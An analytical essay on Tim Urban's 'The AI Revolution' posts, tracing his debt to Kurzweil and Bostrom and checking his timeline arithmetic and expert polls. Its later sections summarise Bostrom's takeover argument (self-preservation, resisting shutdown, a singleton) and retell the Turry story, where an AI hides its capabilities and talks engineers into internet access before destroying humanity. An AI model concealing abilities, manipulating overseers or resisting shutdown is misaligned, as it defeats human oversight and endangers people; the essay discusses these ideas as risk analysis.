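# Tim Urban's "The AI Revolution" and What It Took from Kurzweil and Bostrom

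## The two posts and the books behind them

*The AI Revolution* is a two-part essay by the American writer Tim Urban about superintelligent AI, meaning machines far more capable than any human at almost everything. Urban published it on Wait But Why, the blog he founded with Andrew Finn in 2013. Part 1, "The Road to Superintelligence", came out on 22 January 2015, and Part 2, "Our Immortality or Extinction", followed later that month.

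Urban writes very long explanatory posts for a general audience, illustrated with stick figures. He was not an AI researcher, and his earlier subjects included procrastination, religion and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations). In a May 2015 post on Wait But Why, he said he took up AI because he knew it would be hugely important and he didn't understand it well enough.

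Urban described his method on the podcast of the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018). He starts a topic at two or three on a knowledge scale of one to ten, where a doctorate is a seven or eight. He reads until he reaches about six, then takes the reader through the same learning process in a more entertaining way. For AI he read three books and perhaps 200 articles, some of them technical or philosophical papers, over "maybe two weeks", or some 80 hours. He talked to no one. He also said that any conviction he has about a topic of this kind comes from the people he has read, so he would rather credit them and let readers decide. Because the posts synthesize other people's work, their reliability depends a good deal on his sources.

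### Part 1: from narrow AI to superintelligence

Urban opens Part 1, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted in full with permission, by imagining that a time traveller brings a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock might kill him. To shock someone else as much, the man would have to bring a person to 1750 from about 12,000 BC, because someone from 1500 would not be shocked nearly enough. Urban takes his explanation from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress speeds up exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. If Kurzweil is right, the coming decades should bring far more change than people expect when they extrapolate from the last few.

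Urban then introduces AI, which he divides into three grades. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) does one kind of thing, such as playing chess, filtering spam or translating text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can perform any intellectual task that a human can. Urban borrows his definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at almost everything, from doing original science to judging wisely and dealing with others. ASI ranges from a machine slightly cleverer than us to one trillions of times cleverer. Urban wrote that the world ran on ANI in 2015. The "AI revolution" of his title is the passage from ANI through AGI to ASI.

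Urban also discusses the word "singularity", which the literature uses in two senses. In a 1993 essay, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied it to the moment when our technology's intelligence exceeds our own and the usual rules no longer apply. Kurzweil uses it for the time when technological progress becomes almost too fast to follow, which he puts at 2045. Urban finds the term confusing and mostly avoids it, though he says the idea runs through both posts.

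In Urban's account, getting from ANI to AGI takes both hardware and software. On hardware, he follows Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power. He concedes that nobody knows how to write the software, but he lists three strategies. Engineers could copy the brain, either loosely, as with artificial neural networks, or literally, by slicing a real brain into thin layers, scanning them and running the reconstruction on a computer. They could imitate evolution by letting programs compete at tasks, merging the code of the winners and discarding the losers, with human direction making up for the lack of a billion years. Or they could build a computer to do AI research and rewrite its own code, which Urban thinks might be the most promising strategy.

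Urban also used self-improvement to explain how AI could pass the human level. A machine as intelligent as a person would still have large advantages. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the microprocessors of 2015 ran at two billion cycles a second. A computer can also grow to any size, work without tiring, and pass whatever it learns to every other machine on its network. Urban saw no reason why such a system would stop at our level. If its goal is to raise its own intelligence, each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, so the steps get larger and come faster. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion.

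In Urban's extreme illustration, a system reaches the understanding of a four-year-old, produces a unified theory of physics within the hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. He gives no calculation for the 170,000 figure. Luke Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, pointed out that a lot of knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that learning sometimes means waiting for a slow natural process to finish. Even a one-second experiment is slow for a machine at these speeds. The objection doesn't count against an intelligence explosion itself, but it makes a timetable of minutes hard to believe.

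### Part 2: immortality or extinction

Early in Part 2, on Wait But Why, Urban explains that a smarter machine would not just be a faster human mind, as most people imagine. He thinks the quality of the thinking matters much more than its speed. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster still could not use a set of tools to build an intricate model, or grasp that somebody built the skyscraper it was looking at. A machine only slightly more intelligent than us might be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond the chimp's, so Urban concludes that there is no way to know what ASI will do. He still spends much of the post describing what it might do, but in practice he treats these forecasts as informed guesses.

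Urban spends the rest of the post on when ASI will arrive and what it will do to us. He combines expert polls with his own guess to arrive at a date of 2060. He borrows Bostrom's picture of a species on a balance beam, with extinction on one side and immortality on the other, and argues that ASI will probably knock humanity off it. He takes the hopeful half of the post from Kurzweil, including an end to disease, hunger and ageing and the eventual merger of people with machines.

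The gloomy half is about existential risk, a concept Urban takes from a talk by Bostrom. Bostrom uses the term only for dangers that would affect the whole human species, be permanent, and be devastating or deadly. That usually means extinction, but a future in which all humans suffer forever would also qualify. Such a catastrophe could come from nature, aliens or humans. Bostrom reasons that since neither nature nor aliens have wiped us out in 100,000 years, they are unlikely to do so in the next hundred, which leaves our own inventions. He compares inventing to drawing marbles from an urn. Most are white and do no great harm, a few are red, like weapons of mass destruction, and there may be a black one that kills everybody. Bostrom thinks ASI is the most likely black marble so far. Urban writes that worries such as mass unemployment hardly matter by comparison.

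On this account, ASI is dangerous because it could competently pursue a badly chosen goal, even without malice. Urban illustrates this with the story of Turry, a handwriting machine that wipes out humanity in order to write more notes. He adds that companies and governments are racing one another, and that the first ASI might be able to suppress every rival, in which case humanity gets only one attempt. He ends undecided, wanting everyone to be extremely careful for the sake of all the people who might live in future, but wavering when he considers that ASI might keep him from dying.

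### Three books and a reading list

Three books stand at the head of the reading list that ends Part 2, each with a label from Urban.

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor known for a flatbed scanner, a music synthesizer and a machine that reads print aloud. He joined Google as a director of engineering in 2012. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) uses exponential trends to forecast a merger of human and machine intelligence. Urban calls it "controversial and a lot of fun".

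Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when Urban wrote his posts. Urban called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) "the most rigorous and thorough look at the dangers of AI". The book has roughly three sections, which Brundage (2015) matched to its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", in a review for the journal *Futures*.

James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, came to the subject from outside, as Urban did. His book *Our Final Invention* (2013) is a warning that draws on interviews with people in the field. Urban recommended it as "the best overall overview of the whole topic and fun to read".

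In Part 1, Urban relies mostly on Kurzweil to explain the pace of change. He takes from him the law of accelerating returns, the S-shaped curves in which each new technology rises and levels off, the estimate of the brain's computing power, and the measurement of progress by how much computing $1,000 will buy. He takes little from Bostrom beyond the definition of superintelligence and the remark that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on a wide enough scale of intelligence.

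In Part 2 the balance reverses. Its source notes cite *Superintelligence* six times, Barrat's book three times and *The Singularity Is Near* twice. The notes to Bostrom cover:

- three ways an ASI might serve us (answering questions, carrying out single commands, or pursuing a broad aim freely);
- a fable about sparrows who adopt an owl;
- the list of skills a superintelligence would gain;
- the stage at which it hides its plans;
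- the trouble with a goal like "make people happy";
- a closing image of children playing with a bomb.

Urban took more from Bostrom than the six notes show, since he also credits several ideas to him by name in the text without a note. The notes to Barrat are for a small poll, a comparison between warnings about AI and an official warning about vampires, and the point that computers don't grow tired of their goals. One of the two notes to Kurzweil is for a forecast about nanotechnology, but Muehlhauser looked up the cited page and found it was about something else.

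Eliezer Yudkowsky's influence is easier to miss. He is a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on making very capable AI safe. Two notes in Part 2 cite his essays. One is for the claim that a problem is hard only relative to some level of intelligence. The other is for his proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster, which Urban considered the best attempt anyone had made at a safe goal. Urban also introduces Yudkowsky's terms "Friendly AI" and "Unfriendly AI" without crediting him.

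About thirty more items follow the three books in Urban's source list. Several are by sceptics, but he gives them very little room in the text. He says in one sentence that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor think Kurzweil vastly underestimates the difficulty. He then gives only one argument for doubt, that each step towards greater intelligence may be exponentially harder than the last, which would cancel out the exponential growth, and moves on with "And so on." He also gives one sentence to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought ASI would probably never come. Theodore Modis appears only in the source list, for his article "The Singularity Myth". In a later paragraph, Urban lists common complaints about Kurzweil, including that he extends a pattern in hardware to software, but doesn't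 name anyone who makes them or discuss any of them further. Urban told Y Combinator that he always reads a great deal of scepticism about any opinion he holds, but he included hardly any of it here.

### Reception

By the day Part 2 appeared, readers had shared Part 1 about 22,000 times on social media. People who had worried about AI for years were pleased. *New, Brief Popular-Level Introduction to AI Risks and Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommended Part 1 as clear, reasonably thorough and suitable for sending to friends. One reader there compared the blog to "a very friendly, very accessible Less Wrong". In June the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a recommendation on its website titled *Wait But Why*, in which Guan (2015) called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson".

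Muehlhauser, who worked at MIRI, published the most careful response on 20 May 2015, going through both posts passage by passage. He thought they were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since Kurzweil's book, and he wrote, "In general I agree with Tim's posts". Many of his corrections are small. He replied "No we haven't" to Urban's report that scientists had recently emulated a flatworm's brain.

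Muehlhauser also disagreed with Urban on more basic points. Urban had treated every advance in narrow AI as a step toward AGI, but Muehlhauser expected most of them to be dead ends, as most had been before. Urban had also written that in most current models of how to reach AGI, the machine gets there by improving itself. Muehlhauser responded, "Says who?" He expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI, with self-improvement taking over only after that. If he was right, progress toward AGI would probably be more gradual and easier to see coming than Part 1 suggests.

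This welcome came mostly from one side of the argument. One of Urban's sources was from MIRI, and Muehlhauser ended his reply by inviting mathematicians to apply for jobs there. Approval from such readers is good evidence that Urban represented the literature on AI risk fairly, but much weaker evidence that the literature was right.

Elon Musk's part in this is easy to overstate. The World Science Festival's *Tim Urban*, a speaker's biography, lists him among the blog's readers, and he telephoned Urban in April 2015, three months after the posts. But by Urban's account on Wait But Why, they discussed cars, rockets and solar power, and Musk suggested that he write about those industries. Musk's public endorsement on AI was of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In August 2014, before the posts appeared, he told his Twitter followers that the book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more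 dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*.

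## When superintelligence would come: Kurzweil's curves and two expert polls

Urban expects superintelligence within the lifetime of many of his readers. He supports this in Part 1 with trend curves, most of them Kurzweil's, and in Part 2 with two expert polls.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his law on the idea that each advance helps produce the next. In a transcript published by the Computer History Museum (2013), he compares technology to biological evolution, which also speeds up because it builds each new capability on the last. In technology, for example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the previous chips. The result is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period instead of rising by the same amount.

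No single technology grows exponentially for long, since each follows an S-shaped curve and levels off as it matures. Kurzweil argues that a new technology then takes over, and that many S-curves joined end to end make one long exponential. Computing is his main example. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) treats the integrated circuit as the fifth stage in the history of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expects three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth.

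Urban uses the S-curves to answer readers who think progress has slowed. In the text that Gizmodo Australia reprinted, he grants that 2008 to 2015 was less groundbreaking than the years before, but suggests that a new growth spurt might be brewing. That may be so, but he could give the same reply at any time. If fast progress counts as evidence for the law and slow progress is explained as a gap between two curves, a few years of data can't count against it.

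Urban's time traveller from 1750 is a popular version of the same law. Urban measures history in "Die Progress Units", each being enough change to make a visitor from the past die of shock. The first took more than 100,000 years, the second about 12,000, and the one that ended in 2015 a couple of hundred. The next might take only a couple of decades. In a later talk, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he used George Washington as the traveller. The device illustrates acceleration well but isn't evidence for it, because Urban chose the dates by imagining who would be shocked.

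Kurzweil estimates that at the rate of progress reached in 2000, the 20th century's progress would have taken 20 years. In his essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil (2001) wrote that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at that rate. Dividing 20,000 by 20 gives the claim in Part 1 that this century will see 1,000 times the progress of the last.

Both figures follow if the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If the rate in 2000 is 1, then going back a decade at a time gives ten years at 1, ten at ½, ten at ¼ and so on, which add up to almost 20 years. Going forwards gives ten years at 2, ten at 4 and so on up to 1,024, which add up to 20,460 years. The factor of 1,000 is ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so it depends on the assumption that the rate doubles every decade.

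### Objections to the law

The most basic problem is the lack of an agreed unit of progress. Part 1 repeats Kurzweil's forecast that the years from 2014 to 2021 would bring as much progress as the whole 20th century. That century produced powered flight, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the computer, so the forecast is hard to believe in hindsight. But it is also hard to refute, because Kurzweil never said how to combine such different advances into one total.

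Urban claims that more changed between 1985 and 2015 than in the 30 years before. Muehlhauser likewise wrote that this might be true of information technology but false of energy or transport. He cited Tyler Cowen, Peter Thiel, Robert Gordon and Jonathan Huebner, who think innovation in general has slowed, as well as others who dispute their arguments. He thought most of what Urban says doesn't depend on who is right.

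Productivity growth, which economists can measure, has been slower in many countries since the mid-2000s. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, asked whether slower progress in digital technology could be the reason. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s, about a decade after productivity growth did. So computing can follow something like Kurzweil's curve while the wider economy does not. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil states his law more narrowly than before, as one about information technologies getting exponentially cheaper, but he still credits it with driving improvements in many measures of human well-being.

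Paul Allen, whom Urban mentions only in passing, raised a different objection, the "complexity brake", with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). The more scientists learn about a natural system like the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so further progress gets harder. Allen and Greaves thought that human-level software would require a detailed understanding of human cognition, which faster hardware could not supply. They added that Kurzweil's law, unlike a law of physics, only describes past trends, which could stop.

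Kurzweil replied that a trend can be predictable even if the events behind it are not, just as a gas follows regular laws although its molecules move randomly. He also argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring looks, because the genome holds only a modest amount of information and the brain repeats patterns many times. In a passage quoted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, he had already answered the general complaint that software lags behind hardware. He wrote that software also improves exponentially, though with a longer doubling time, and that reverse engineering the brain would show how to build human-level intelligence.

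AI developers mostly avoided the brake by training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data, without first understanding how the brain works. Kurzweil had not stressed this route in 2005 either, but it supports his view that hardware matters. The basic idea of the neural network is decades old. Kurzweil calculates that the computing power a dollar buys rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and he argues that networks with many layers became practical only then.

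### Brain power for $1,000

The price of computing is the easiest part of Kurzweil's argument to test. To estimate the brain's capacity in calculations per second (cps), he took a professional estimate for one region and scaled it up by weight to the whole brain. Urban calls this "a little iffy", but notes that Kurzweil repeated it for several regions and always got a total near 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) cps.

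The fastest supercomputer in 2015, China's Tianhe-2, exceeded that figure, at 34 quadrillion cps. But it cost $390 million and used 24 megawatts, while a brain uses 20 watts. Kurzweil proposed tracking how much computing power $1,000 buys instead. Urban put this at 10¹³ cps in 2015, a thousandth of the human level, and expected it to reach the full level by 2025. Kurzweil had earlier predicted 2020, according to a timeline printed in the German trade magazine Computerwoche.

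Urban's date doesn't follow from the rule he cites for it. Computing power per dollar would have to double every year to rise a thousandfold in ten years, but Urban cites Moore's law, which he describes as a doubling about every two years. At that pace, it would rise only 32-fold in ten years and take until about 2035 to rise a thousandfold. The yearly doubling comes from his other figures, in which the computing power that $1,000 buys grows a thousandfold every decade, starting from a trillionth of the human level in 1985.

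Measured rates vary a good deal. Kurzweil now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, and says a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that performance per dollar for AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which means doubling every 21 months or so. For hardware near the best value on the market, AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, found a doubling time of 3.7 years, with data up to early 2017. Starting from Urban's 10¹³ in 2015, these rates give very different dates:

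| Doubling time | Rise in ten years | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (needed for Urban's date) | 1,024-fold | 2025 |
| 16 months (Kurzweil) | about 180-fold | 2028 |
| 21 months (Epoch AI) | about 54-fold | 2032 |
| 2 years (Moore's law in Part 1) | 32-fold | 2035 |
| 3.7 years (AI Impacts) | about 6.5-fold | 2052 |

Even at Kurzweil's own rate, then, 2025 was too early. How much computing power $1,000 bought that year depends on what counts as a calculation. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, meaning the number of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits each one handles. With 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second, just under a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

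Chips can do more calculations per second when the numbers are less precise. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit calculations and notes that AI training usually runs faster, at lower precision. It also leaves out the costs of electricity and cooling. Kurzweil has said in a talk that a recent Nvidia chip does half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. That makes 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, a twentieth of 10¹⁶.

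The estimate for the brain is at least as uncertain as the one for the computer. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. By that measure, $1,000 bought roughly a brain's worth of computing in 2025, and Urban was about right. Whether the forecast succeeded depends on which of two rough estimates is used, and they differ by a factor of a hundred.

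Even an accurate curve for hardware would not be enough to predict when AGI will arrive. Kurzweil conceded in Edge's *The Singularity* that whether we would have the software was the more controversial question. Muehlhauser pointed out that an AGI might not need as much computing power as a brain, since evolution produces poor designs. More computing power lets engineers use a less efficient design. The curve is good evidence that computing will keep getting cheaper, but someone still has to guess how much of it AGI needs. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces his 2045 date for the singularity largely to an extrapolation of hardware, combined with a similar guess about how much machine computation would be enough to disrupt society.

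### The Müller–Bostrom poll

Urban turned to experts for dates that take software into account. His main source is a poll that the philosopher Vincent Müller ran with Bostrom in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports 170 replies from 549 people invited, a response rate of 31%.

They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead of AGI because they thought the term AGI might put some people off. They defined HLMI as a machine able to match a typical human in most professions. Urban treats this as equivalent to AGI, but it is less demanding than his own definition of AGI, which covers every intellectual task.

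Urban writes that the experts were at "a series of conferences", which is true of only two of the four groups:

- **PT-AI:** participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of claims for easy progress.
- **AGI:** participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, held in Oxford in December 2012.
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence.
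- **TOP100:** the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming no major disruption held science back. They then gave the probabilities that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of HLMI. Finally, they divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table shows medians for the first two questions and means for the outcomes, adding together the two good options and, separately, the two bad ones.

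| Group | Replies | HLMI: 10% / 50% / 90% | Superintelligence within 2 / 30 years | Good / bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 10% / 60% | 41% / 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 15% / 90% | 53% / 36% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 5% / 55% | 61% / 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 5% / 50% | 60% / 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 10% / 75% | 52% / 31% |

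Urban reports the bottom row of the table. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, more than any other, and it expected both HLMI and superintelligence soonest. Muehlhauser thought Urban should have used the most-cited researchers' answers instead. Their median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050 rather than 2040, which he didn't consider a big difference. The gap is wider on the later step to superintelligence. The AGI group gave a 90% chance that it would come within 30 years after HLMI, while the most-cited researchers gave 50%.

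The medians also leave out some doubt, because Müller and Bostrom excluded anyone who ticked "never", as 4% did for the 50% question and 16.5% did for the 90% question. They also worried that people who find the idea confused would not reply. Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check, they urged 28 non-respondents by email to reply and got three more answers. These gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but three answers are too few to be sure.

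In an earlier poll, taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 respondents thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. That question set a higher bar than HLMI, which may explain much of the difference between the two polls' results. Müller and Bostrom also noted that predictions tend to fall about 25 years after they are made. The 2040 date was 25 years ahead when Urban published it. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to get well-founded predictions.

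### How Urban got to 2060

The poll had no question about the date of superintelligence, so Urban estimated it on Wait But Why. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30. Urban guessed that the same respondent would have given it a 50% chance within about 20 years. That guess is reasonable, because a straight line between the two answers gives 19 years. He added 20 years to 2040 and got 2060.

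He describes this as a ballpark estimate. But in the next sentence he calls 2060 "the median opinion", and later in the post he writes, "The median expert put that moment at 2060", though no expert had done so.

The sum also has a mathematical flaw. Medians can't simply be added, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts expect HLMI in 10, 30 and 80 years, and superintelligence a further 30, 5 and 20 years later, respectively. The median wait for HLMI is 30 years and the median for the second step is 20, which makes 50. But the experts' own totals are 40, 35 and 100 years, and the median of those is 40.

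A similar problem arises within a single expert's forecast. If an expert thinks each step could take far longer than its most likely time, the time needed for a 50% chance that both are finished can be much longer than the sum of the 50% times for each step. The answers on HLMI are skewed this way, with 18 years between the 10% and 50% dates and 35 between the 50% and 90% dates. Without each respondent's full forecast, nobody can say whether 2060 is too early or too late.

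If one does the sum anyway, the most-cited researchers' answers are a better basis for it, because the length of the second step doesn't have to be guessed. They gave 2050 for HLMI and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that, which adds up to 2080, 20 years later than Urban's date.

### A poll of enthusiasts

Urban backs up the first poll with a second, which Barrat ran with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Urban calls it recent in Part 2, but it dates from 2011. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that Barrat and Goertzel emailed two questions to people who had attended that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Of the more than 200 people who had registered, sixty replied.

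The first question was when AGI would arrive, "however I define it". Urban gives the results as 42% before 2030, 25% by 2050, 20% by 2100, 10% later and 2% never. He finds this "pretty similar" to the larger poll. The results are similar, but the two polls aren't independent, because the largest group in the Müller–Bostrom poll came mainly from the next meeting in the same series. *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010), a blog post about an even earlier poll at these conferences, observed that the people who attend them are the AI researchers most likely to believe in general AI.

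Urban left out the second question, which asked whether AGI would be a net positive for humankind. About 85% said it would. This is weaker support for the hopeful half of Part 2 than it looks, because respondents could only choose "true" or "false", and someone who was 60% confident counted the same as someone who was certain. A year later, Müller and Bostrom let a similar group give probabilities, and its average estimate for existential catastrophe was 24%, the highest of the four groups they polled.

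### Forecasts in 2026

Since Urban wrote, Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, while many other forecasts have moved earlier, closer to his. He cites a 2018 survey in which experts put human-level AI at around 2060, and says that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2029. He also describes a mistaken prediction by Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, who said in October 2014 that getting a machine to describe a picture would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least two decades. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it.

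There is still no agreement. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) said 2047. The most-cited researchers of 2013 had also said 2050, but for HLMI, which only has to match a typical human in most professions. The 2026 question set a much harder test, so expectations may have changed even though the year is the same.

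Laboratory leaders expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Legg gives a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Legg's milestone may be much easier than the panel's, which would explain some of the gap, but Hassabis's is demanding and his date is still about two decades earlier than the panel's. People who run laboratories see new systems before anyone else, but they also have a commercial interest in optimism, and their forecasts are no easier to check in advance than the ones Urban collected.

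## The danger: Bostrom's argument, Barrat's book and the story of Turry

Urban takes most of his case for the danger of ASI from Nick Bostrom, who argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that extinction is a plausible default outcome if people build a superintelligent machine before they know how to control it. The argument has several steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Bostrom writes in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, but he thinks the alternatives are worse, including the view that we can safely ignore the subject for now.

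### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A machine could be far better than us at all of these and still have counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay as its only final goal. If he is right, we can't rely on a superintelligent machine to notice that its goal is silly and choose a better one. Urban makes the same point on Wait But Why, citing Barrat, when he writes that computers, unlike people, don't get "over" things.

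The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. To argue that a bad goal is likely, Bostrom adds that it is easy to write a program that checks how many digits of pi a machine has calculated, but very hard to write one that measures human flourishing. A programmer who mostly cares about "getting the AI to work" would therefore choose a simple goal. Urban repeats this almost word for word. The argument applies to developers who write the goal by hand and are in a hurry.

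Bostrom then argues that very different final goals lead to similar instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve the final one. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. People threaten the first two because they could switch the machine off or rewrite its goal, and their bodies contain atoms it could use for something else. Urban says the machine could kill people without hating them, just as people cut their hair without hating it.

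Bostrom qualifies this argument. A machine might have no reason to avoid being switched off if it expected its makers to build a successor with the same goal. It might change its own goal to win the trust of others. If it had rivals of similar power, grabbing resources might not be worthwhile.

The argument also assumes that the machine will pursue its goal as far as it can. Bostrom argues that giving it a limited goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, wouldn't solve this. The machine could never be completely certain it had made a million, so it would always gain a little by counting them again or building more computers to check its reasoning. Telling it to accept any plan with a 95% chance of success may not help either, because the first such plan it finds might be the most extreme one. Bostrom leaves open the possibility of a solution, but warns that finding one is much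 harder than convincing yourself that you have.

### From takeoff to a single AI in control

A machine with a bad goal is much less dangerous if people have time to notice and correct it. Bostrom therefore asks how long the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence would last. He calls it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. His basic formula is:

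rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but the machine later supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one.

In one of Bostrom's worked examples, improvement gets easier in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. If people contribute a constant effort, c, intelligence grows at the rate c × I, and he sets c so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. When the machine starts to contribute effort equal to its own intelligence, the rate becomes (c + I) × I. From the moment the machine contributes as much as the people do, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. At 18 months the formula goes to infinity,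 so physical limits would have to limit the growth.

The result depends on the assumption about recalcitrance. If improvement became harder in proportion to intelligence, the machine's extra effort would only cancel out the extra difficulty, and progress would be steady. Bostrom gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, the machine's owners could buy more computers, or the machine could quickly gain a vast amount of knowledge by reading the internet. The second reason applies only if the machine reaches human level before reading the internet. Developers now train large language models on much of the internet from the start, so most of that gain comes before human level.

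Urban reports that Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff is the most likely. Bostrom actually concludes that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely" and that nobody can rule out a slow one. Even his explosive example takes well over a year, which makes it a medium takeoff by his own definition. Most of the experts in the Müller–Bostrom poll also gave low odds to a transition within two years.

The speed of a takeoff matters because it affects whether one project can get far ahead of the rest. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources would let it dominate the world completely. To see how large leads usually are, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb and human spaceflight. The loser was between one and 60 months behind. A fast takeoff would be over before a rival that far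 behind had started its own. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably develop side by side.

A moderate takeoff could leave one project dominant or several competing. Suppose it lasts a year, with nine months of gradual progress before the machine does most of the work of improving itself and three explosive months after that. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the explosive stage. It could then disable the others and form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Urban uses the word for an ASI that rules the world, but Bostrom's definition also covers a world democracy. The danger comes from a singleton run by a machine with the wrong goal.

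This route to disaster requires every step to hold. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%, which would still be an enormous risk but far from a certainty. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and philosophical argument can't supply them. It can show which claims someone would have to believe to expect this disaster, and where an objection would have to apply.

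### Turry

Urban turns the argument into a story. Robotica, a start-up with 15 employees, is developing Turry, a machine with a robotic arm that handwrites marketing notes reading "We love our customers." Turry photographs each note and compares it with samples of human handwriting, and the system rates the note good or bad. Turry's goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep improving.

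Turry improves faster than the engineers expected and learns to hold conversations. When they ask what would help it, it asks for more examples of casual English. The easiest way to supply them is an internet connection, which company rules forbid for any AI that teaches itself. Competitors are close behind, so the engineers connect Turry for an hour. A month later, everyone on Earth chokes to death. Turry takes the planet apart to make paper, pens, solar panels and copies of itself, then sends out probes to do the same elsewhere.

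Urban explains afterwards that Turry had become superintelligent before it asked for the connection, and had hidden this. Its goal never changed. Most of the plot comes from *Superintelligence*:

| In Urban's story | In Bostrom's book |
|---|---|
| A trivial goal, which Turry pursues without limit | A factory AI that turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips |
| Turry hides its intelligence and acts helpful | The "covert preparation" phase |
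| It talks the engineers into an internet connection | An "escape", in which the AI persuades its keepers to give it access |
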